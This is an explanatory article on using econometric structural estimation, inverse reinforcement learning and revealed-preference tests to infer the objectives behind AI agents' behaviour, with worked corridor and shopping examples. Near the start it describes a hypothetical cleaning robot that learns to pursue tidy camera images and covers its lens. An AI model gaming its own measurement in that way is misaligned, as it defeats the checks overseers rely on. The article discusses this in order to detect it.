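# Structural estimation as a method for inferring the objectives behind AI behaviour

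## What is structural estimation, and how does it apply to an AI agent?

Structural estimation is a method from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, for inferring what a decision maker values from its choices. The analyst writes down an explicit model of how the agent chooses, in which the agent acts as if it were maximising an objective (a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or steps). The analyst then looks for the version of the model that makes the observed choices most probable. Economists developed the method to study commuters, firms and maintenance managers. Researchers now also apply it to AI systems, including language models and reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward).

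Structural estimation bears on a known difficulty in testing AI agents. The same behaviour can fit different objectives. Suppose developers train a cleaning robot by rewarding it whenever its camera shows a tidy room. The robot may learn to pursue either tidy rooms or tidy pictures. Both objectives lead to the same actions whenever the camera has a clear view, so a score of 99 clean rooms out of 100 in such tests fits either one. The actions differ only when the robot gets a chance to cover the lens. Experimenters have trained agents that pursue the wrong objective in roughly this way, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

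That score is a reduced-form metric, which means it summarises behaviour without assuming a model of why the agent acts. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the presence of such a model to distinguish structural from reduced-form work. They note that machine learning has the same division, since a program can imitate an expert's actions or try to recover the reward behind them.

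### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The standard example of structural estimation is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which used ten years of records to study Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. He typically replaced an engine after about five years and 200,000 miles. He did so about 57,600 miles earlier on the company's newer buses than on its 1975 models, even though a replacement for the newer buses cost about 25 per cent more. These averages are accurate, but they don't explain why he replaced the more expensive engines sooner.

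In Rust's structural model, the state is the mileage since the last engine replacement, and the action is to keep or replace the engine. Keeping it brings an operating cost that rises with mileage. This cost includes Zurcher's own estimate of the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down on the road, which isn't recorded in any ledger. Replacing the engine costs a lump sum and resets the mileage to zero. Zurcher weighs the costs of later months along with this month's. The unknown parameters are the lump sum as Zurcher perceives it and the rate at which operating costs rise with mileage.

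With only these parts, the best plan is to replace every engine once it reaches a certain mileage. Zurcher's decisions don't fit this plan, since he replaced one engine at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300. Rust therefore added costs that Zurcher could see and the analyst could not, such as those of a component failure or a workshop with no free bay. The model then gives a probability of replacement at each mileage, and the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions is the product of their probabilities. A computer tries different sets of cost parameters, works out the best plan under each, and keeps the set that gives his decisions the highest likelihood.

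The estimates explained why Zurcher replaced the more expensive engines sooner. He acted as if monthly maintenance costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, but by only $1.70 on the 1975 buses. When maintenance costs rise that much faster, earlier replacement makes sense despite the engine's higher price.

Rust also tested how far ahead Zurcher looked by fitting the model once with no weight on the future and once with almost full weight. Across 8,156 monthly observations, the far-sighted version had a log-likelihood of −6,055.3, against −6,061.6 for the short-sighted one, which makes the records roughly 600 times as probable under foresight. However, Rust's own tests rejected pooling the newer and older buses, and the evidence within each group is weaker, with p-values of about 0.03 and 0.05. The difference vanishes if the cost function may take any shape, an early sign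 that there are limits to what can be inferred from choices. *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, a later replication, resolved discrepancies in the data processing and arrived at essentially the same p-values.

The end of the study is the part most like the robot's case. Engine prices had hardly changed over the years, so a regression of replacements on prices could not show how Zurcher would respond to a different price. Rust used the two fitted versions of the model to predict how many engines the company would buy at other prices. The predictions match at the actual parts price of 4,343 dollars because the fitting procedure forces them to. At other prices they differ, with the short-sighted Zurcher buying more engines when they are cheap and fewer when they are expensive. Every observation was made near the price where the predictions match, just as every test of the robot with an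 uncovered camera is made where the competing explanations predict the same behaviour.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas gave economists a reason to want parameters that stay the same when the environment changes. Governments at the time tested policies by simulating them on large systems of equations fitted to past data. Lucas pointed out that those equations summarise people's decision rules, which people choose to suit the conditions they face. A new policy changes those conditions, so people change their rules and the fitted equations no longer hold.

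In Lucas's best-known example, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level, and they produce more when prices rise faster than they expected. While average inflation stays steady, an econometrician will find a stable relation between inflation and output, and may conclude that raising inflation will raise output. If the government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and the extra output disappears. Lucas granted that the models of his day forecast well in the short run, but denied that this was evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

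The remedy was to estimate things that a change of policy leaves alone, such as tastes and costs, and to recompute the decision rule for the new conditions. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to language models in *XChoice*. They estimate the weights behind how models and people divide up a day, whereas most evaluations count how often the models' answers match people's. Calling a parameter structural does not make it stable, so they check theirs by changing the mix of people in the data and measuring how far the estimates move. Developers can also retrain an AI agent and change its objective along with everything else, so we can hope for stability only when the same fixed agent is placed in a new environment.

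### Values, policies and the softmax rule

Rust's model is a Markov decision process, the framework that reinforcement learning also uses. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking an action in a state, probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent weights a reward $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0$ only the current step's reward counts.

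A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability with which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for an action now plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of arriving in state $s'$ and choosing well from there on. An objective fixes these values, but the analyst still needs a rule that turns values into choices, mistakes included. The usual one is the softmax choice rule:

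$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\lambda Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\lambda Q(s,a'))}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is the precision, which measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1. If the agent chooses between two actions that differ in value by 1, it picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at a precision of 1, and 95 per cent of the time at a precision of 3.

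Daniel McFadden derived the rule in the 1970s for problems such as a commuter's choice between car, bus and subway. The Nobel Prize (2018) summary of his work starts with a commuter who always takes the best option. The utility of option $a$ is $v(a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $v(a)$ is the systematic part and $\varepsilon(a)$ is a part that the analyst cannot see and treats as a random shock. Economists call this a random utility model. McFadden assumed that the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, under which a shock falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-\lambda x})$.

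Suppose the shock to option $a$ is $x$. Option $j$ fails to beat $a$ if its own shock is below $x + v(a) - v(j)$. Multiplying these probabilities over all the rivals, and averaging over the possible values of $x$, gives

$$P(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \lambda e^{-\lambda x} \exp\left(-e^{-\lambda x} D\right) dx, \qquad D = \sum_j e^{\lambda (v(j) - v(a))}$$

where the sum runs over every option, $a$ included. Substituting $t = e^{-\lambda x}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-tD}\,dt = 1/D$, and $1/D$ is the softmax formula with $v$ in place of $Q$.

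Rust extended the result to agents who look ahead. The same formula holds with $Q$ in place of $v$, provided that the shocks are drawn independently each period and affect the future only through the action the agent takes. The value of a state then also has a closed form, $V(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_a \exp(\lambda Q(s,a))$, so a computer can solve for all the values together.

An AI agent may not have private information like Zurcher's about the state of his workshop, but there are other reasons to use the softmax formula. Some training methods add a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the reward. Rawat and Rust show that under one of them, soft Q-learning, the best policy is exactly the softmax. For agents trained in other ways, using the formula means assuming that the more reward a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it.

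### Three steps for an AI agent

Applied to an AI agent, the procedure is short to state:

1. Specify the candidate objectives, as reward functions written down in advance.
2. Derive the policy that each one implies, by solving for its action values and applying the choice rule.
3. Compare the likelihoods, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each policy gives to the actions the agent actually took.

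For the cleaning robot, one candidate objective would reward tidy rooms and the other would reward tidy camera images. In a room with nothing to put over the lens, both imply the same policy, so no amount of data from that room can distinguish them. If a cloth is within reach, a robot following the second policy would very likely use it to cover the lens. A few trials might then show which candidate fits the robot's behaviour better. They could not show that either is right, because in the third step the analyst ranks only the candidates proposed in the first.

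An AI agent is in one respect easier to study than Zurcher, because the analyst can sometimes control its environment. Rust could not double the price of engines to see what happened, and he had to estimate the transition probabilities. An analyst who controls the agent's simulator knows its transition probabilities and can build the room with the cloth in it to see what the agent does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the phrase "simulator omnipotence" for the position of reinforcement learning researchers, who own the process that generates their data and can run it millions of times.

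The framework is harder to apply to language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the response as the action, so the random utility model applies directly. But the softmax formula sums over every available action, and nobody can list every response a model might write. The calculation becomes manageable when the analyst has the model choose from a short list of answers.

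### Inverse reinforcement learning

In machine learning, this task is called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed actions and dates from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models, in which forward-looking agents choose repeatedly among a few actions. Rawat and Rust describe the two approaches as having developed independently but now using similar mathematics, with the same softmax probabilities and the same equation for the values. O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reports a 2021 result by Sanghvi and colleagues that maximum causal entropy, a leading form of inverse reinforcement learning, is equivalent to Rust's estimator when rewards are a weighted sum of features.

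The early versions differed in how they explained mistakes. Ng and Russell's agent takes the best action with a set probability, say 0.7, and otherwise picks at random. Rust's agent responds to shocks in its preferences. O'Briant finds that researchers can fully recover the rewards with Rust's model but not with Ng and Russell's, because Ng and Russell's agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a harmless one. The frequency of its mistakes therefore carries no information about how much it stood to lose.

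Economists wanted to use the inferred objectives to predict behaviour under new policies and to judge who would gain, whereas engineers mostly wanted a reward they could use to train another machine. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, which used data from 110 million Google Maps trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. An engineer can accept any reward that produces good routes, but someone who wants to know what an existing agent pursues cannot, so their position is closer to the economist's.

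Famous game-playing programs can also be read as econometrics. On this reading, the chess program Deep Blue contains a calibrated value function, meaning that its makers set the weights without formally estimating them. Bonanza, which plays the Japanese game shogi, has a value function estimated by Rust's method. AlphaGo, the Go program, has a first policy network that learned to predict expert moves. This network is a neural-network form of an estimator of choice probabilities that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993. AlphaGo's value network is equivalent to a 1994 method that estimates values by simulating future choices. In these examples the AI system does the estimating, whereas an analyst of AI behaviour estimates the system's own objectives.

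### Two meanings of "objective"

Rust hypothesised that Zurcher's decisions coincide with an optimal replacement rule. The likelihood is the same whether Zurcher did sums on paper, followed a rule of thumb or went by the sound of the engine. Few buses had run beyond 300,000 miles, so several cost functions fitted about equally well but gave different predictions for very old engines. Rust therefore supplemented the recorded decisions by showing Zurcher the replacement curves and asking which looked like his own practice. Zurcher chose the ones that level off at a 7 or 8 per cent chance of replacement each month.

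An agent's "objective" can mean a description of its behaviour, in the form of a reward function that fits what the agent does when combined with a choice rule. It can also mean a part of the agent's internal workings that represents the goal and steers its choices. Structural estimation measures the first. Suppose one program holds only a table of the best move for each square of a maze, while another stores the exit's location and searches for a route to it. Both take the same steps, so "reach the exit" has the same likelihood for both, though only the second program represents the exit. If someone moves the exit, the first program still goes to the old location, while the second finds a new route. An analyst who records these new choices will have to change the description of the first program, but learning whether either program represents a goal requires examining its internal workings.

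## How does the method work on one small example?

Suppose a developer trains an agent in short corridors of three squares. The agent starts on the middle square and steps left or right, which takes it to one of the ends and finishes the run. During training a coin always lies at the right-hand end, and the agent earns a reward for reaching it. By the end of training it nearly always goes right. Three candidates might describe what it has learned:

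- A: reach the coin.
- B: reach the right-hand end.
- C: no objective, so every step is random.

The example is invented, though researchers have run real experiments much like it in a video game called CoinRun.

Candidates A and B each assign a reward of 1 to their own target and 0 to anything else, so the better step is worth 1 more than the worse one. In the training corridors, the coin is at the right-hand end, so both candidates imply the same best step and, at any given precision, the same probability of taking it. The ratio of their likelihoods is therefore exactly 1, however many training corridors the developer watches.

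The developer now builds ten test corridors with the coin at the left-hand end. The agent goes right in eight of them and left in two. To compare the candidates, suppose the analyst fixes the precision at 2. The softmax rule then gives the better step a probability of

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}} = 0.8808$$

and the worse step a probability of 0.1192. If B is right, the agent took the better step eight times and the worse step twice. If A is right, it was the other way round. The log-likelihoods are

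$$\begin{aligned}
\text{B:}&\quad 8\ln 0.8808 + 2\ln 0.1192 = -5.27\\
\text{A:}&\quad 2\ln 0.8808 + 8\ln 0.1192 = -17.27\\
\text{C:}&\quad 10\ln 0.5 = -6.93
\end{aligned}$$

The log-likelihood of the agent's ten steps is 12 units higher under B than under A, so the steps are about 163,000 times as probable under B.

### How much of the lead was assumed

Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the precision times the difference in value:

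$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{right})}{\pi(\text{left})} = \lambda\,\big(Q(\text{right}) - Q(\text{left})\big)$$

Each step to the right therefore adds $\lambda$ to B's lead over A, and each step to the left subtracts $\lambda$. The agent made six more steps to the right than to the left, so with a precision of 2, B's lead is 12. With a precision of 4, the same ten steps would have given a lead of 24, but B's log-likelihood would have dropped to −8.18, which is worse than that of random stepping. This is because an agent with a precision of 4 makes about one mistake in 56 steps, and if B is correct, this agent made two in ten.

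We can fit the precision by maximum likelihood, as Rust fitted Zurcher's costs, instead of choosing it by hand. If $p$ is the probability of going right, B's log-likelihood is $8\ln p + 2\ln(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = 0.8$, where the precision is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$ and the log-likelihood is −5.00.

Candidate A has a harder time. An agent that wants the coin should go left at least half the time, however careless it is. The nearest A can come to eight steps right out of ten is an even chance of each, which means a precision of zero. At that precision A is the same model as C, with a log-likelihood of −6.93. (If the precision could be negative, A would fit as well as B, by describing an agent that reliably avoids what it values.)

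Fitting the precision reduces B's lead over A from 12 units to 1.9, or odds of about 7 to 1. Most of the first lead came from the assumed precision. When the analyst assumed that the agent rarely makes mistakes, eight mistakes in ten steps were almost impossible under A. When the precision is fitted instead, noise can explain all eight. More data can restore the lead even with a fitted precision. With 100 test corridors and the same proportion of steps to the right, B leads by 19.3 units.

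Fixing the precision at 2 is convenient, but training data can give a better reason for it. Suppose the agent went right in 881 of 1,000 training corridors. A and B make the same prediction for those corridors, so both imply a precision of 2 there. If the analyst then fits a single precision to the training and test corridors together, B's lead returns to 11.8 units. The training data cannot separate A from B on their own, but they show how reliable the agent is. The lead now depends on the agent being as reliable in the new corridors as in the old ones, and an agent that has never seen a coin on the left may well be less reliable.

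### Bayesian comparison and the penalty for parameters

A Bayesian comparison starts with a prior probability for each candidate, multiplies it by that candidate's likelihood, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With equal priors and the precision fixed at 2, B has a probability of 84 per cent, C has 16 per cent, and A has about one chance in 190,000. The Bayes factor is the factor by which the data change the odds between two candidates. Here it is the ratio of their likelihoods, which is 163,000 for B against A.

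When the precision is unknown, a Bayesian analysis averages the likelihood over all its plausible values, whereas maximum likelihood estimation uses only the value that fits best. Suppose that under either A or B, the probability of taking the better step is equally likely to be anything between a half and 1. The Bayes factor for B against A is then about 30. A now explains the data worse than random stepping does, because it fits badly at nearly every precision in that range.

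*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applies the same rule to puzzles in which an agent collects keys and unlocks doors to reach one of several gems. After every move, the program updates the probability that each gem is the agent's goal. These probabilities change sharply when, for instance, the agent picks up a key it would not need for the red gem.

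Averaging over parameters can be laborious, and many researchers use a shortcut called the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ is the number of choices and $\hat{L}$ is the highest likelihood the model can reach. Lower scores are better. The first term penalises extra parameters because they almost always improve the fit. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person chose. Such a model fits the data perfectly but can't predict choices in any other situation.

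| Candidate | Log-likelihood, precision 2 | Log-likelihood, fitted precision | BIC, fitted precision | Probability, averaging over precisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: right-hand end | −5.27 | −5.00 | 12.31 | 78% |
| C: random steps | −6.93 | −6.93 | 13.86 | 19% |
| A: coin | −17.27 | −6.93 | 16.17 | 3% |

With the precision fitted, A and C have the same likelihood, but A has the worse BIC because BIC penalises its extra parameter, which doesn't improve the fit. The BIC difference between B and C is small. Half of it is 0.78, which corresponds to odds of about 2 to 1, while the full average gives 4 to 1. BIC only approximates that average, and the approximation is rough with ten observations.

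Before trusting such a ranking, the analyst can test it on artificial agents whose objectives are known. Wilson and Collins call this model recovery. They simulated five models of how people choose between two slot machines, with 1,000 choices in each run, and used BIC to infer which model had produced each run. When the precision could be close to zero, they correctly identified runs from the most complex model only 30 per cent of the time. Raising every precision by 1 made the models much easier to tell apart.

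The corridor is simple enough for this check to be exact. With ten test corridors, BIC selects B only if the agent goes right at least eight times. An agent that pursues the right-hand end with a precision of 1.386 goes right that often in 68 per cent of experiments, and one with a precision of 0.5 in only 21 per cent. For an agent that steps at random, BIC wrongly selects B in about 5 per cent of experiments, and A equally often. With a hundred corridors, BIC would select B for the agent with a precision of 0.5 in nearly two thirds of experiments.

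### Vuong's test

A difference in log-likelihood might also be due to chance. If one model is a special case of the other, as C is of B with precision set to zero, the analyst can use standard tests to check whether the extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would explain. With precision fixed at 2, neither A nor B is a special case of the other. *Likelihood Ratio Tests for Model Selection and Non-nested Hypotheses* (Vuong, 1989) introduced a test for such pairs. Its null hypothesis is that both models are equally close to the process that produced the data. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler criterion, under which the closer model has the higher expected log-likelihood on new data.

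For each choice $i$, the analyst computes $d_i$, the logarithm of its probability under B minus the logarithm of its probability under A. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. If the models are equally close, $z$ roughly follows the standard normal curve in large samples. In the corridors, $d_i$ is +2 for each of the eight steps to the right and −2 for each of the two steps to the left. The sum is 12 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so $z = 2.37$, with a p-value of about 0.02.

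Doubling the assumed precision doubles both the sum and the standard deviation, so $z$ remains 2.37. Assuming a more reliable agent inflated the raw lead, but it doesn't change $z$. The same test of B against random stepping gives $z = 0.66$, which is no evidence either way. The ten corridors are fair evidence that the right-hand end explains this agent's behaviour better than the coin does, but much weaker evidence that the agent has an objective at all.

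Vuong's test is valid even when both models are false, so a significant result means only that one is closer to the truth than the other. When the precision is fitted, A and B coincide at a precision of zero, and statisticians call such models overlapping. If this shared model is the best version of both A and B, the true differences $d_i$ are all zero and the normal approximation fails. Vuong's original procedure handles this with a preliminary test. *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models* (Liao and Shi, 2020) offers a version that needs no preliminary test and keeps its error rate in large samples whether the models are nested, overlapping or entirely separate.

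### Solving longer problems

The values of the two steps are harder to work out in a five-square corridor than in the three-square one, because an agent that starts in the middle and goes the wrong way can turn round. Suppose the agent pursues the right-hand end with a discount factor of 0.9 and expects to make no later mistakes. If it goes right first, it collects the reward on its second step, so the reward is worth 0.9 at the start. If it goes left first, it collects the reward on its fourth step, so the reward is worth only $0.9^3 = 0.729$ at the start. The gap is 0.171, and at a precision of 2 the agent goes right first only 58 per cent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.5, the gap is 0.375 and the agent goes right first 68 per cent of the time. To estimate the discount factor, an analyst has to recalculate these values for every number tried.

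Rust analysed Zurcher's records with the nested fixed-point algorithm, which does this in two loops. The outer loop adjusts the unknown parameters until no change raises the likelihood. The inner loop solves the agent's decision problem again for each set of parameters the outer loop tries. In Rust's model the agent also anticipates its future shocks, so the value of each square depends on the values of its neighbours. The computer has to find a fixed point, which is a set of values that satisfies all the equations at once.

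The inner loop takes most of the computation. Rawat and Rust say that the number of operations in one step of the usual fast solver grows with the cube of the number of states, unless the problem has special structure to exploit. A maze of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 states, so a single step takes on the order of a trillion operations. If the coin can lie on any square, the state must also include the coin's position, which raises the number of states to 100 million.

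Some searches take less computation than the nested fixed-point algorithm. O'Briant compared that algorithm with a projection method on grids of 5 by 5 squares. The projection method looks for rewards under which a simulated agent visits each kind of square about as often as the real agent, giving less weight to later visits. After O'Briant adapted it to use random shocks to preferences, it had to solve the decision problem up to 20 times less often and ran up to 27 times faster, with slightly lower accuracy.

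Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop. The fitted precision of 1.386 in the corridor example was simply the logarithm of the observed odds, 8 to 2. Choice frequencies reveal differences in value in the same way in longer problems, and they also show how the agent will behave later. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how often the agent takes each action in each state. Economists call these frequencies conditional choice probabilities.
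2. For each feature that might carry a reward, such as reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end, compute how much of it the agent would collect after each action if it went on behaving as observed.
3. Treat the value of an action as a weighted sum of these totals, plus a correction for the random shocks, and find the weights that make the choices most probable.

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the computer solves one system of linear equations for each feature and one for the correction, however many sets of weights it tries afterwards. With the coin and the right-hand end as features, it solves three systems. The drawback is statistical noise. If the analyst has seen the agent only ten times in some state, an observed frequency of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.13, and the error carries over into the estimated objective. States that the agent never visited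 have no observed frequencies. Rawat and Rust describe a remedy that Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira published in 2002, which uses the first estimates to compute better choice probabilities and then repeats the procedure. If the procedure converges, it reaches the same answer as the nested algorithm with less computation.

Neither method is practical for an agent that plays a video game from the images on the screen, since nobody can list the states. The developer could instead train a fresh agent on each candidate objective and use its action probabilities in the likelihood. In the coin example, the developer would train one new agent to reach the coin wherever it lies and another to reach the right-hand end, then check which behaves more like the original. This requires at least one full training run per candidate. Rawat also warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy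 without any sign that something went wrong. If the agent trained to reach the coin learned badly, that objective could appear to fit the original agent's behaviour less well for that reason alone. The developer should therefore train several agents per candidate and check that each does well at its own objective.

When the candidate rewards form a continuous range, the analyst can't train an agent fully for each one. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method that Rawat and Rust describe, therefore trains an agent for only a few iterations each time it adjusts the reward. This saves a great deal of computation, but the analyst then compares the real agent with one that has not finished learning.

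Other estimators use simulation instead of a likelihood. The analyst simulates agents with different parameters and keeps the parameters whose runs best match the real runs on chosen statistics, such as the share of runs that end on the right. The estimate doesn't use any information that those statistics leave out.

Tan and colleagues found another way to reduce the computation, for agents that plan as they go. Computing a complete plan for every possible goal in advance is infeasible in all but the simplest puzzles, so their program keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent has gone past the end of it or departed from it. In many of their test puzzles, this took orders of magnitude less computation than a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning. The reduction relies on the assumption that the agent itself plans in stages.

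### Why an AI agent is an easier subject

The easiest way to strengthen the evidence in the corridor example is to run more corridors. Rust could not do this with Zurcher, but the developer can run 90 more within seconds and can work out beforehand how many are worth running. If the agent goes right 80 per cent of the time, each test corridor adds an average of 0.19 units to B's lead over random stepping, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 should take about 24 corridors.

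The developer can also choose what goes into the corridors, for example by removing the coin. An agent that pursues coins would then have no reason to prefer either direction, while one that pursues the right-hand end would still go right. A person in such a series would remember the earlier corridors and might get bored or guess the purpose of the experiment, but the developer can restore a trained agent to exactly the same condition before each run. Many reinforcement learning agents also compute an explicit probability for each action, so the developer can read off what Hotz and Miller had to estimate from frequencies.

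If the agent is deterministic, repeated runs in the same corridor add no information, because it takes the same step every time. After a hundred such runs, the calculation that gave a lead of 19.3 units would count one observation as a hundred. To learn more, the developer has to vary the corridors by changing their length, their appearance or the position of the coin.

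## Does the agent behave as if it had an objective?

The ten test corridors gave hardly any evidence that the agent pursues an objective, and adding candidate objectives doesn't settle whether it does. In a likelihood comparison, some candidate will always rank first, even if the agent's choices are so inconsistent that no fixed objective could have produced them. Revealed preference theory, a branch of economics, gives the conditions under which a set of choices is consistent with maximising some fixed utility function. An analyst can check these conditions without proposing any candidates.

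### A shopper that contradicts itself

Suppose an AI shopping agent spends 10 dollars a week on apples and bread, and the prices change between two weeks.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought for 10 dollars | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 dollar | 2 dollars | 2 apples, 4 loaves | 5 dollars |
| Week 2 | 2 dollars | 1 dollar | 5 apples | 8 dollars |

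In week 1 the agent bought the mixed basket, although it could have bought the five apples and had 5 dollars left to spend. If having more is always better for it, the mixed basket must be worth more to it than the five apples. In week 2 it bought the five apples, although the mixed basket would have left it with 2 dollars, so the five apples must be worth more than the mixed basket. No fixed utility function can satisfy both conditions.

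The agent has violated the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. Under this axiom, an agent that buys basket A when it could afford B never buys B when it could afford A. The generalised axiom also rules out contradictions that run through a chain, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If a chain of choices of any length leads from A down to Z, the agent never buys Z when A would have cost strictly less. The word "strictly" allows for indifference, since an agent that values two equally expensive baskets the same may buy either.

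### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that the generalised axiom captures everything that utility maximisation implies for choices of this kind. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes the theorem as a test for AI systems. Suppose an analyst has a finite list of purchases, in which the agent bought basket $x_t$ at prices $p_t$. Then three statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
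2. There are numbers $u_t$ and $m_t > 0$ such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,
$$u_s \le u_t + m_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t)$$
3. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function ranks each basket the agent bought at least as high as every other basket it could have afforded at the time.

In the inequality, $p_t\cdot x$ is the cost of basket $x$ at prices $p_t$. We can read $u_t$ as the utility of the basket and $m_t$ as the value of an extra dollar. For the shopping agent, the inequalities are $u_2 \le u_1 - 5m_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2m_2$. Adding them gives $5m_1 + 2m_2 \le 0$, which is impossible when $m_1$ and $m_2$ are both positive.

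When the numbers do exist, they supply a utility function that fits:

$$U(x) = \min_t \big\{u_t + m_t\, p_t\cdot(x - x_t)\big\}$$

Under this function, any basket that cost no more than $x_t$ at the time scores at most $u_t$, and $x_t$ itself scores exactly $u_t$ because the inequalities hold.

Because the conditions are equivalent, an agent that passes would also pass any other test of utility maximisation based on these purchases. But many utility functions usually fit the same purchases, and Andrews stresses that an agent can be perfectly coherent while pursuing something terrible.

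### How large is a violation, and how easy is the test?

A single slip violates the axiom, so Afriat later proposed an efficiency index to measure how serious the violations are. The analyst multiplies every budget by a number $e$ between 0 and 1 before working out which baskets the agent could have afforded. With a smaller $e$, fewer baskets count as ones the agent turned down. The index is the largest $e$ at which the violations disappear. For the shopping agent it is 0.8, because below that level the week 2 budget no longer covers the mixed basket. The agent then no longer counts as having turned that basket down in week 2, which removes the contradiction.

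According to Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, 0.8 means that whichever well-behaved utility we attribute to the agent, in at least one week it could have reached the same utility for about 20 per cent less. Under some such utility, it could not have saved noticeably more than that in any week. Many economists would instead read 0.8 as meaning that the agent wasted 20 per cent of its money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, disputes that reading with an example that has the same proportions as the shopping case. Had the agent bought each basket in the other week, it would have paid 13 dollars for the two instead of 20, a saving of 35 per cent.

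Echenique accepts this wording but objects to using the index to rank agents. In his example, Alice follows one set of tastes in nine periods out of ten and another in the tenth, while Bob alternates between the two, yet both score 0.8. Someone testing an AI agent would want to tell these two cases apart.

A high score also means little if almost anyone would get one. Economists check this with Stephen Bronars's method, which simulates agents that choose at random from the same budgets and counts how many fail. In the two-week example, a basket picked at random in week 1 has a one in three chance of being affordable in week 2, and vice versa. A violation requires both, so only one random shopper in nine fails. If the budget changes while relative prices stay the same, nobody can fail, so a useful test needs relative prices that vary enough for the budgets to cross many times.

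An agent with a simple habit can pass even a test that nearly all random agents fail. For example, an agent that always spends half its money on each of two goods will pass on any set of budgets, because that habit happens to maximise the product of the two quantities.

### Budget experiments on language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran this kind of test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each run the model made 25 choices, each time dividing 100 points between two goods at random prices. The pairs of goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. Nearly all the simulated random choosers (99.9 per cent) violated the generalised axiom. The model's efficiency index averaged between 0.997 and 0.999 over 100 runs for each pair of goods,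 while people given the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

The researchers then stated the prices as points per unit instead of units per point. The budgets stayed the same, so an agent with a fixed objective over the goods would have chosen as before. The model's average index fell to about 0.9 for three of the pairs and to 0.698 for the money shared with a stranger. When the model had to pick from 11 listed baskets instead of naming its own, the averages ranged from 0.780 to 0.908. People's scores also dropped with these changes, but by less.

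The preferences Chen and colleagues estimated from the original wording add to the doubt. On a scale where 0.5 means equal weight on both goods, the model's weights for the four pairs were 0.508, 0.504, 0.512 and 0.501, while people's ranged from 0.513 to 0.735. The model also responded to prices in nearly the same way for all four pairs. It could have produced this pattern by using one rule for reacting to prices, whatever the goods, and such a rule satisfies the axiom perfectly.

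With language models, it is also unclear which answers belong to the same agent. Rawat points out that the classical theory assumes one agent facing explicit budgets, whereas these tests use a prompt in place of the budget. Andrews recommends assigning the model one role for a whole batch of questions and checking consistency only within that batch. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen, which found that models complied with the axiom substantially less when given roles such as "biotechnology expert". Andrews also notes that a test with two goods and a few dozen budgets is easy compared with what one could ask a language model.

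### When choice is random

The axioms assume that every choice is deliberate. An agent that follows the softmax rule sometimes picks the worse option, so its choices are inconsistent even if its objective never changes. The analyst has to test the probabilities of such an agent's choices.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that an agent which picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. The softmax rule with one fixed score per option implies much more, because the log odds of picking A over C must equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If the agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, it must pick A over C 88 per cent of the time.

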